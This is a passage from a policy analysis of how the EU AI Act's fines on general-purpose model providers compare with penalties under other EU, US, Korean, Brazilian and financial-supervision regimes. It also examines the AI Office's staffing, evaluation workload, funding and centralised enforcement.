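Each share is the fine divided by the whole group's turnover in the year before the decision, or in the nearest year with published figures, converted at average exchange rates. For Google's latest fine, Startmag's *Why the EU fined Google 890 million euros* gives Alphabet's 2025 revenue as $402.8 billion, or roughly €356 billion. For Temu, NewsGhana's *EU Fines Temu €200m Over Dangerous Baby Products* gives the 2024 revenue of its parent, PDD Holdings, as $54 billion.

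Of these fines, the Android fine came closest to its ceiling, at about 44%, while each DMA fine was less than 2% of the maximum. The ceiling in the AI Act is therefore a poor guide to what a provider will pay. Orvane, the invented developer with a turnover of €10 billion, could be fined up to €300 million. At the same fraction of the ceiling as in the Android case, its fine would be about €130 million. At Temu's fraction it would be €20 million, and at the fraction in each of Google's two DMA decisions, about €4 million.

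These figures can't show which law deters best. They leave out companies that complied from the start and those that settled, and they cover very different conduct, from shutting out rivals to writing a poor risk assessment. A low share of turnover may reflect a lenient authority, a minor breach, or a company that also sells many other products. A fair test would apply a percentage and a fixed cap to the same conduct by similar companies, and no authority has done that.

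### The Digital Services Act as a preview

The DSA resembles the AI Act more closely than competition law does. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission department that enforces it also enforces the AI Act.

The Commission's first fine under the DSA was €120 million against X, for breaching transparency rules. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its advertising repository was too unreliable for researchers to use. The third breach concerned researchers' access to public data. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, according to *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (Brussels Signal, 2026).

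The Commission addressed the fine to Elon Musk, X and xAI Holdings, so each appealed separately to the General Court on 16 February 2026, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports. The DSA, like Article 101 of the AI Act, refers to the turnover of the "provider", not the undertaking. If the General Court rules on how far up the ownership chain the Commission may go, the ruling could help settle whose turnover counts for a model provider.

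The Temu case is the closest parallel to a breach of Article 55. The Commission fined Temu for assessing its risks badly, not for selling dangerous toys. The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* reports that Temu relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence from its own service. To show that the assessment was too optimistic, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products on Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the phone chargers it bought failed basic safety tests.

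A case about an AI model could follow the same pattern. A provider might report that its model gives little help with cyberattacks. If the Commission then evaluated the model under Article 92 and found that it gave far more, the gap would suggest that the provider's own assessment was inadequate. The provider could also respond as Temu did. In *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), Temu said that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. Frontier developers replace their models so often that almost any decision about them will be out of date in the same way.

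Outside complaints also helped. The consumer organisation BEUC complained about Temu in May 2024, five months before the Commission opened proceedings, and later published its own product tests. Under the AI Act, consumer groups have no formal right to complain about a model provider, but they can publish tests of its models.

AliExpress received the largest DSA fine so far, €550 million, in July 2026. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission found the company had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products and had not properly evaluated whether it had enough resources to monitor them. The company had 193 million European users, so the fine came to about €2.85 per user. Mondaq's *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million* quotes the Commission as basing the amount on the nature of the infringements,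 the number of users affected and the duration, which ran until at least June 2025. These reasons overlap closely with the factors in Article 101, but the Commission's explanation gives no formula that a model provider could use to predict its own fine.

Most DSA cases have not ended in a fine. By December 2026 the Commission had opened more than a dozen proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission hesitant, but it replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake.

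### How long cases take

The three DSA fines came an average of about two years after proceedings opened. At that pace, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic that began in December 2026 would end around December 2028. Some cases take longer. The Commission opened an investigation into Meta in April 2024 and accused it on 3 December 2026 of doing too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta faces fines* (2026) notes that the company would have months to defend itself before a final decision.

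The DMA was supposed to be faster than competition law because it lists forbidden practices in advance, so the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove harm to competition. The Apple and Meta decisions took 13 months, but Google's took 28. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission opened the Google case on 25 March 2024, gave its preliminary view on 19 March 2025 and issued its decisions on 23 July 2026. Google's defence, feedback from other companies and talks about possible changes took up the last 16 months.

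That is still much quicker than the Shopping case, where the Commission took more than six and a half years to reach a decision about related conduct. Simpler rules seem to help, but a company with good lawyers and something to negotiate over can still use up much of the time they save. The AI Act is somewhere in between, because a missing training summary is easy to prove, but showing that a risk assessment is inadequate requires judging what a competent developer would have done.

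### Appeals and collection

Large competition fines have a mixed record in court. Besides the cases in the table, the Commission fined Qualcomm €997 million in 2018 and Google €1.49 billion in 2019 over its AdSense advertising business. The EU courts annulled both of these fines and Intel's, which together were worth about €3.5 billion. They left the other two older fines, Google's Shopping and Android fines, almost intact, at about €6.5 billion. The AdSense case is still open because EU lawyers have appealed to the Court of Justice, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google hit with €890m fine by EU*.

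The Commission lost the Intel case mainly because of its economic analysis of whether the company's rebates could exclude an equally efficient rival. It will not need that kind of analysis under the AI Act. The Qualcomm case is more relevant, because the General Court also found procedural mistakes that had harmed the company's defence, including poor records of meetings with third parties. The AI Office could make the same record-keeping mistake, because it will collect much of its evidence from outside experts, downstream companies and whistleblowers.

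A company can take many years to overturn a fine. The Commission fined Intel in May 2009 and finally lost in October 2024, more than 15 years later. In 2023 it imposed a smaller fine of €376 million for the part of the infringement that the courts had left standing. Intel also claimed about €593 million in interest on the original fine, more than half the amount of that fine. An unsound fine can therefore cost the EU budget money and damage the Commission's credibility.

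Whether an authority collects a fine depends on what happens during the appeal. A company that challenges a Commission fine normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, which secures the money even if the case lasts ten years. Under Irish data protection law, by contrast, the regulator can't collect until a court has confirmed the fine or decided the appeal. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 but collected only about €20 million by early 2026. Fines under the AI Act follow the Commission's system, so companies have much less to gain from delaying a case.

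### Fixed caps in American AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers face this penalty if they fail to publish the required documents, make false statements about catastrophic risks, fail to report an incident or don't follow their own safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a court decides the amount. The Commission sets the fine itself, and a company that wants to challenge it has to sue.

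New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the act, and the Attorney General sues for penalties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

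The maximum penalty in New York's law fell by 90% before the law applied to anyone. The version that the legislature first passed had limits of $10 million and $30 million, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Technology groups lobbied hard against it. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and signed them in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

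Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is a similar law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the three state laws as an emerging common framework for safety documents, incident reports, enforcement and whistleblowers. Illinois adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits could deter breaches more than a somewhat higher penalty would, because an auditor who reads a company's records each year makes discovery more likely.

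### What daily counting changes

Several American proposals would set daily penalties. New York's "RAISE Act 2.0" would allow up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day and also block state laws on AI development for three years.

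The lowest of these daily maximums is in a Senate bill that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that it would also require developers to share new models with the government before release. Schatz, Warner and Senator Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill but failed.

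The penalty in the Schatz–Warner bill is less certain than the rest. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts it at up to $250,000 per violation per day in one place and $250,000 per day in another. For a developer with ten violations, the maximum would be ten times as high under the first version. Mills also dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 1 September, a week too late, so the penalty figure needs checking against the bill.

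The next table applies the American maximum penalties to a single violation and compares the total after a year with Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $402.8 billion. It assumes a court would count a continuing breach of the current state laws as one violation.

| Law or proposal | After one day | After 30 days | After one year | Year's total as a share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 0.00025% |
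| New York, RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | 0.00074% |
| Schatz–Warner bill, as Mills reports it | $250,000 | $7.5 million | $91 million | 0.02% |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million | $30 million | $365 million | 0.09% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), repeat violation | $3 million | $90 million | $1.1 billion | 0.27% |

Alphabet takes in $1 million of revenue about every 78 seconds. The harshest proposal, applied at its maximum rate for a whole year, would cost the company about the same share of its revenue as the EU's DMA fines did in July 2026. Those fines were far below the maximum the DMA allows. The AI Act would allow a fine of about $12 billion, or 3% of Alphabet's revenue.

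Daily penalties pass 3% of revenue sooner for a smaller developer. If a developer has annual revenue R and the daily maximum is d, the total passes 3% of revenue after 0.03 × R/d days. The first row below uses $500 million, the revenue above which California and New York both define a frontier developer as large. The second row uses $39 billion, roughly Anthropic's expected turnover for 2026 if its revenue had stopped growing in June.

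| Annual revenue | $250,000 a day | $1 million a day | $3 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 60 days | 15 days | 5 days |
| $39 billion | 13 years | 3.2 years | 13 months |
| $402.8 billion | 132 years | 33 years | 11 years |

Daily penalties are therefore toughest on the smallest companies the laws cover. At $1 million a day, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would owe 73% of that after a year. Daily penalties can also reach laboratories that have raised billions but sell almost nothing. For such a laboratory, a penalty of $1 million a day would exceed the AI Act's €15 million limit in less than three weeks. RAISE Act 2.0 seems intended to cover these laboratories, since it would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

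Another federal bill sets a minimum fine instead of a maximum. It would fine a developer at least $100,000 for each day it keeps a model available without giving the National Security Agency the required access for testing. The Attorney General would first have to give the company notice and seven days to comply, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The minimum ensures that a company that openly refuses pays something, but it comes to only $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

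Per-violation penalties can add up to even more than daily penalties when each affected customer counts as a separate violation. American consumer protection laws often set penalties of only a few thousand dollars per violation, but in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most US states over addictive features and harm to children, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. That is several times the largest fine in the table of EU cases. The fixed caps in frontier AI laws are unlikely to multiply this way, because those laws mostly regulate documents and incident reports, and each company has few of these.

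### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has one of the lowest caps on fines of any national AI law. The Ministry of Science and ICT can fine a company up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for violations such as failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative or ignoring a corrective order. The government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Alphabet earns $20,000 in less than two seconds, so the law depends almost entirely on companies' willingness to comply and their wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

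Brazil combines the two kinds of limit. Under its data protection law, the maximum fine is 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, but never more than 50 million reais (about $9 million) per infringement. The AI bill that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024 used the same formula. If R is the group's Brazilian revenue in reais, the ceiling is

maximum fine = min(50 million, 0.02 × R)

Brazil's data protection law limits fines to the lower of a percentage of revenue and a fixed sum, whereas the AI Act uses the higher of its two amounts. The two Brazilian limits are equal at a revenue of 2.5 billion reais. The percentage applies below that level and protects small companies from a ruinous fine. The fixed sum applies to companies above it, so their maximum fine falls as a share of revenue as they grow. The first fine under the law, in 2023, was 14,400 reais and went to a very small telephone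 marketing company. This design is much more lenient towards start-ups than Article 101, but for companies that build frontier models it has the same weakness as a plain fixed cap.

### Fixed bands for credit rating agencies

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised credit rating agencies directly since 2011. Like the AI Office, it is a central EU supervisor for a small, technical industry that a few American companies dominate. But ESMA is an agency with its own legal personality, and it sets fines much more mechanically.

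The law sets a band for the basic fine for each type of infringement, with the most serious ones at €500,000 to €750,000. ESMA chooses the lower end of the band for an agency with turnover below €10 million, the middle for one between €10 million and €50 million, and the upper end above that. It then multiplies the basic fine by fixed coefficients, such as 2 for intent and 0.4 for prompt and complete self-reporting. The total may not exceed 20% of the agency's turnover, but must at least equal any profit the agency made from the infringement.

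Agencies can therefore estimate their fines far better than model providers can, and they know how much reporting themselves would reduce a fine. However, the top band covers every agency with a turnover above €50 million, so ESMA starts from the same amount for a medium-sized agency as for one with billions in sales. It can reach a larger total only by finding several infringements or fining several subsidiaries.

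| Agency | First fine | Second fine |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch | €1.38 million (2016) | €5.13 million (2019) |
| Moody's | €1.24 million (2017) | €3.70 million (2021) |
| Scope | €640,000 (2020) | €2.20 million (2024) |

ESMA fined each of these agencies twice within four years, and the second fine was roughly three to four times the first. The second fines were for a different problem, conflicts of interest. Still, a fine in the low millions does not seem to have made the agencies check their other procedures very thoroughly.

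The fixed bands also affect companies unevenly. Scope, a Berlin agency much smaller than its American rivals, paid €2.2 million in 2024, twice the €1.11 million ESMA imposed on S&P the year before. Moody's 2021 fine of €3.7 million was about 0.08% of the group's turnover, not far below the 0.14% for Apple's DMA fine. Fixed bands can therefore weigh about as heavily as turnover-based fines if the companies are small enough, but the same €3.7 million would be about 0.001% of Alphabet's turnover.

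A mechanical method for calculating fines does not prevent disputes about fault either. In 2018 ESMA fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for issuing credit ratings without authorisation. The joint Board of Appeal of the European financial supervisors agreed that the banks had broken the rules but found that they had not been negligent, and ESMA withdrew the fines in 2019. Article 101 also requires intent or negligence, so a model provider could use the same defence where a duty was unclear.

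In 2024, EU legislators adopted a regulation that put ESMA in charge of companies that rate firms' environmental and social record, with fines capped at 10% of annual turnover. They evidently preferred a percentage to the bands of fixed amounts, even though ESMA had years of experience in using those.

### Whether fines changed conduct

Companies often change their behaviour before they are fined. Google had already started testing new ways of presenting hotels, flights and shopping results when the Commission fined it in July 2026. At the end of November, Meta settled part of a DSA case by promising that users could report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and it has four months to make the change. Meta risked a fine of more than €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie. But it faced several pressures at once, and nobody can say how much the maximum fine influenced its decision.

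After its fine, Temu had to submit an action plan by 28 August 2026, and the Commission backed the plan in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). The fine came with a legal duty to fix the problem and a threat of periodic penalty payments, so the plan is evidence for the combined effect of all three, not for the effect of the €200 million fine alone. Model providers probably don't face those daily penalties.

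Google's Android case suggests that the design of an order can matter more than the size of a fine. After fining Google €4.34 billion, the Commission got it to show users of new phones a screen for choosing a search engine. Russia's competition authority had earlier fined Google only 438 million roubles (about $8 million) over similar conduct and obtained a choice screen too. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo compared how search engines' market shares moved after such changes with how they moved in places without them. Google's share fell by less than one percentage point in Europe but by more than ten in Russia. Yandex, a strong local rival in Russia, probably explains much of the gap, but the far larger European fine didn't make up for the lack of such a rival in Europe.

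The GDPR's arrival is a test of how companies respond to the threat of a high percentage fine. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. By the end of the year, the overall drop had disappeared, and it lasted only for advertising suppliers, the category that regulators were examining most closely. The maximum fine stayed at 4% of turnover throughout, so companies seem to have reacted first to the new law and then to how likely they thought enforcement was. The study can't fully separate fear of fines from other reasons, such as websites first removing too many suppliers and later restoring the ones they needed.

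*Cartels: The Probability of Getting Caught in the European Union* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) estimates that a cartel's annual chance of detection is about 13%, based on how long the cartels convicted by the Commission since 1969 had lasted. At that rate, a cartel that ran for five years would have about a 50% chance of being caught (1 − 0.87^5). The true figure is probably lower, because the data include only cartels that were caught. Skipped safety tests may be even harder to detect than cartels, because a cartel has customers who are overcharged and members who can report it in return for immunity.

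Surveys suggest that each case also influences other companies. In a 2007 study for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, which could fine companies up to 10% of turnover, Deloitte questioned more than 200 competition lawyers and about 200 companies. The lawyers' answers implied that companies had abandoned or changed about five planned cartels for every one the authority acted against, and the companies' answers implied 16. These estimates are rough, given the gap between them, and respondents may exaggerate how law-abiding they are. Both groups ranked criminal penalties above fines as a deterrent.

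The best evidence for fixed penalties comes from American water pollution law, which limits civil penalties to a fixed sum per day for each violation. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) compared how often pulp and paper mills broke their pollution limits before and after regulators fined a mill in the same state. An additional fine reduced the state's violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the improvement came from the regulator's tougher reputation, which also affected the other mills. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

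Those fines were small by the standards of the DSA or DMA, so a modest penalty can work if companies see it as a sign that more will follow. The mills knew the regulator would soon notice a breach, because they had to report their discharges every month and pollution is easier to measure than the quality of a safety test. Frontier developers have less reason to expect a breach to be noticed quickly, but there are few of them and they watch one another closely, so the Commission's first fine would probably influence them all, whatever its size.

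## Staff, expertise and money for supervising frontier developers

A fine deters a developer only if the developer expects the AI Office to notice a breach. Finding a weak safety test is harder than reading a paper mill's monthly pollution figures. The AI Office needs staff who can read a developer's report critically and test the model themselves, and it has few of them.

### How many people work on supervision

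Published staff figures differ by date and by how much of the office they cover. Voss, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, gave an early count in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave another in September 2025. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports Virkkunen's June 2026 answer to a parliamentary question about staffing. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a Politico report, cover only the safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* covers both units that supervise companies, the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit.

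| Date | Whole office | Staff working on supervision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | Not given | 36 in the safety unit | The Next Web |
| About 1 August 2026 | Not given | 71 in the two units together | Politis |
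| 2 August 2026 | Not given | 37 in the safety unit | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |

The safety unit appears to have shrunk over the summer. Virkkunen may have counted people whom the later counts left out, such as trainees or officials on loan from national governments, or some staff may have left. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that one evaluator recently left, who had worked on safety evaluations for OpenAI as a consultant before he joined the Commission in early 2025.

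If the safety unit had 36 or 37 people, Regulation and Compliance had about 35, not all of whom work on models.

The office has grown much more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Voss counted 85 six months after that start, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts the total at 125 in late 2025, still below the planned opening size.

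At the end of July 2026 the Commission was advertising contract posts in both supervisory units, and it expected about 40 to become available during 2027, according to Politis. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) puts the number at 38 and describes the staff expansion as already under way, but most of the new staff will probably arrive in 2027.

The 38 new posts that AP reports may not do much for the supervision of frontier models. In December 2025 the Commission told member states that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for the AI systems it was about to take over, such as ChatGPT. It could find 15 of them by moving existing staff, according to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), which leaves 38 new posts. The match with AP's number may be a coincidence. If it isn't, most of the new staff will work on those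 systems instead of helping the people who supervise models, and some of those people may have to move to the systems too.

### Why hiring is slow

Transformer reports that the office's job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, over eight times the top of that range, and a few earn hundreds of millions.

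The EU has since started a larger recruitment drive, though not specifically for the AI Office. insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* describes a competition for 240 AI specialists, with pay starting at €8,911, apparently per month, or about €107,000 a year. Candidates had until 13 October 2026 to apply. They then have to take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, knowledge of their field and written communication. Candidates with other offers may not wait for the results. Uuk told Transformer that the office had already lost candidates who took other jobs while their applications were pending.

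Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Commission is under political pressure to keep a balance among 27 nationalities. Both constraints shrink an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the European experts most in demand often moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

The two posts that mattered most for attracting scientists, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no permanent head for about 18 months, during which Lucilla Sioli ran it alongside the whole office. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant in September 2025. The Commission therefore finished the Code of Practice before filling either post.

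In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel warned that the office would struggle to recruit technical staff without a well-qualified adviser, and urged the Commission to look beyond its own officials. The Commission eventually did so, choosing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

The office has still hired some strong people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and the safety unit's early staff came from Google, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. According to Virkkunen, most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experience is useful for investigating this summer's break-ins, but less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

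The office may find it as hard to keep such people as to find them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico that the office needed competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. The Commission has instead advertised contract posts, which usually run for a limited period.

### What outside experts add

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts nearly doubles the number of people the office can consult on models, but it adds far less working time because its members have other jobs. If each gave the office 20 days a year, the total would be 1,200 days, about what six full-time employees work in a year. The European Parliament's research service notes that national authorities can also ask the panel for support (EPRS, 2026).

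The panel is also new. It formally started on 2 August 2025, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), which predicted delays. The Commission appointed the members ten months later, and they first met shortly before the enforcement powers began.

Contractors can add to the AI Office's own staff time. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that in 2025 the Commission prepared a €9.08 million tender for technical help with supervising general-purpose models. Five of its six lots each cover one type of risk, such as loss of control. For each risk, contractors develop evaluation tools, hold workshops on how it could arise, draw up a standard assessment procedure and monitor the risk over time. The sixth lot is for software that runs AI agents through many different tests, which should save staff time.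 At an assumed €1,000 a day, the whole budget would buy about 9,000 days of work. Officials would still have to decide what to test, judge the results and defend them in court.

Evaluators without close ties to developers are scarce. Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models even smaller than the safety unit. METR, one of the leading evaluation organisations, has about 30 staff, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, and focuses almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. Irregular also has relevant experience, but it is Anthropic's testing partner, and the Commission would have to weigh that relationship before appointing it.

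### How large the office should be

Pour Demain has made the most specific recent proposal. According to Christoph, it published a study that found the office's planned funding and staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Neither his summary nor Pour Demain Europe's *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety*, a job advertisement that describes the organisation's work, explains how the study arrived at 160. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger AI oversight, so the number is best read as an informed proposal from one side of the debate.

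Voss wanted more people sooner, and in December 2024 he called for over 200 staff in the two supervisory units by the end of 2025. In August 2026 the units had only about a third of that number. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, they will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. That figure overstates progress towards Pour Demain's target, because the target covers only work on models and the two units also do other work.

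In May 2026 Voss and four other members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Replying to the parliamentary question in June, Virkkunen gave the current staff numbers, mentioned the support available from ENISA and pointed out that companies would soon have to answer the office's requests. The recruitment drive followed in July. Pour Demain claims some of the credit for it in an advertisement meant to attract applicants. The claim is plausible but hard to check.

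### Who pays

The AI Office depends on the general EU budget. The Act, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so critics of the office's size have little they can enforce. The Commission proposed to pay for the new posts on AI systems from the Digital Europe Programme, which also supports the development and use of digital technology.

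The Commission has a separate source of income for supervising large platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines pay an annual fee towards its costs, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income. Virkkunen promised to expand the team that enforces that law to 200 people by the end of 2025, according to Voss. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act.

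The AI Act includes no such fee for model providers. The platform formula would work badly for them, because a developer that makes no profit would pay nothing, however much supervision its models required. A fee based on turnover, like the one ESMA charges credit rating agencies, would work better. If supervisors cost €150,000 each per year, including overheads, 160 of them would cost €24 million a year. A fee of 0.01% of turnover would raise about €36 million from Alphabet alone.

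Legislators would have to amend the Act to introduce a fee. The money could pay for computing power and contractors fairly quickly, but it would not by itself change the EU's pay scales or its citizenship rule.

### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks. It began with £100 million. Transformer, citing the Centre for Future Generations, gives a figure of €46.5 million for the AI Office, less than half as much. The UK institute pays more than normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025.

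Comparing total staff both overstates and understates the gap between the AI Office and the British institute, because the two do different work. Much of the AI Office's work has no British equivalent, since the institute does not enforce a law, write decisions or defend them in court. Much of the AI Office also has nothing to do with testing. A better comparison is between the institute's 90 technical staff and the technical majority of the EU's safety unit, somewhere between 20 and 40 people.

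The institute got access to Mythos before the Commission did, although neither had the power to demand it at the time, so its expertise and existing relationship with the developer probably helped a lot. The Commission now has legal powers to demand access, while the institute could still do little if a developer refused.

The EU and the UK could also share some of the work. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are developing common evaluation methods, according to Christoph. Shared methods would save the AI Office from designing every test itself. It would still need its own evidence to impose a fine, because a company must be able to challenge the findings against it.

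### How much work there is

About ten companies received the August questions on safety and security, which gives a rough idea of how many the office supervises closely. If these ten developers each release four models or major updates with systemic risk a year, that makes 40 releases. If 25 people in the safety unit each do technical work for 200 days a year, they have 5,000 working days between them.

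The amounts of time in the table are assumptions too, but they show which task takes up the most staff.

| Task | Times a year | Days of work each time | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a developer's report on a new model | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Check a developer's safety framework and security | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Analyse a serious incident | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Provide technical evidence for a formal case | 2 | 300 | 600 |
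| Test a model thoroughly (six people for eight weeks) | 40 | 240 | 9,600 |

Everything except testing takes 3,400 days, which leaves 1,600, enough to test six of the 40 releases. Contractors could test about 12 more each year if they spent all of their 9,000 days over three years on testing. To test every release itself, the office would need 65 technical staff, or 38 if each developer released only two models a year. The British institute already has more than that.

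The current staff can plausibly read what developers send them, question the weak points and check whether companies have published training summaries. The August requests show that they can handle correspondence with dozens of companies at once. They can also test a few models a year in depth, particularly for cyber risks, where they have the most experience.

The office can independently check only a minority of frontier models before release. For the rest, it has to rely on the developer's own tests and choose carefully which ones to repeat. Biological risks are even harder to check because the office needs outside specialists to judge whether a model's advice would work. Monitoring how models behave after release would require more staff, and the estimate above doesn't include time for it.

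Formal cases could stretch the office further. The Digital Services Act team is larger and can draw on long experience of competition cases, yet it has produced only three fines. If the Commission opens proceedings against both OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, the specialists who understand the break-ins will have to help build the cases, answer the companies' objections and explain the technical evidence to lawyers. Many of them should also be examining the two companies' next models.

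## Why enforcement was centralised and how independent it is

There are practical reasons for letting the Commission alone enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the main ones are the shortage of specialists and the limited value of local knowledge. If national authorities enforced the rules, each would need its own specialists to examine the same models from the same ten or so developers, and most would struggle to find such specialists. The AI Office's safety unit has 36 to 38 people, which is fewer than one and a half for each of the 27 member states. Knowledge of a national market would also help little with a model that a company trains in California and sells in the same form throughout the EU.

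Member states were also slow to set up the authorities they needed for the rest of the Act. Many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them, according to an association of testing and certification companies that Kroet quoted that November.

### The experience of data protection

Legislators could have copied the GDPR's enforcement system, which gives cross-border cases to a lead authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. That authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. Companies avoid 27 parallel investigations, but the EU then depends on one national regulator, which for most large American platforms is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

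Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, write that the Irish authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. The percentage comes from noyb, a privacy group often in dispute with the authority, and is several years old. It also probably makes the authority look worse than it is, because complaints that the two sides settle also end without a decision.

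Two large cases are better evidence. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. The Irish authority's draft decision on Meta's data transfers contained no fine, but the Board intervened, which led to a €1.2 billion fine in 2023. The system corrected a lenient regulator in both cases, but each dispute added eight to ten months.

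Enforcement also varies widely between countries. In 2024 Germany's authorities issued 416 data protection fines, Spain's 281 and Italy's 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each, according to Zenner and Koomen.

A lead-authority system for AI models would probably have sent most frontier cases to Dublin, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all have subsidiaries. Mistral AI would have answered to a French regulator. In November 2023, during the negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that AI model developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. A national authority might therefore have been under pressure to protect a local company.

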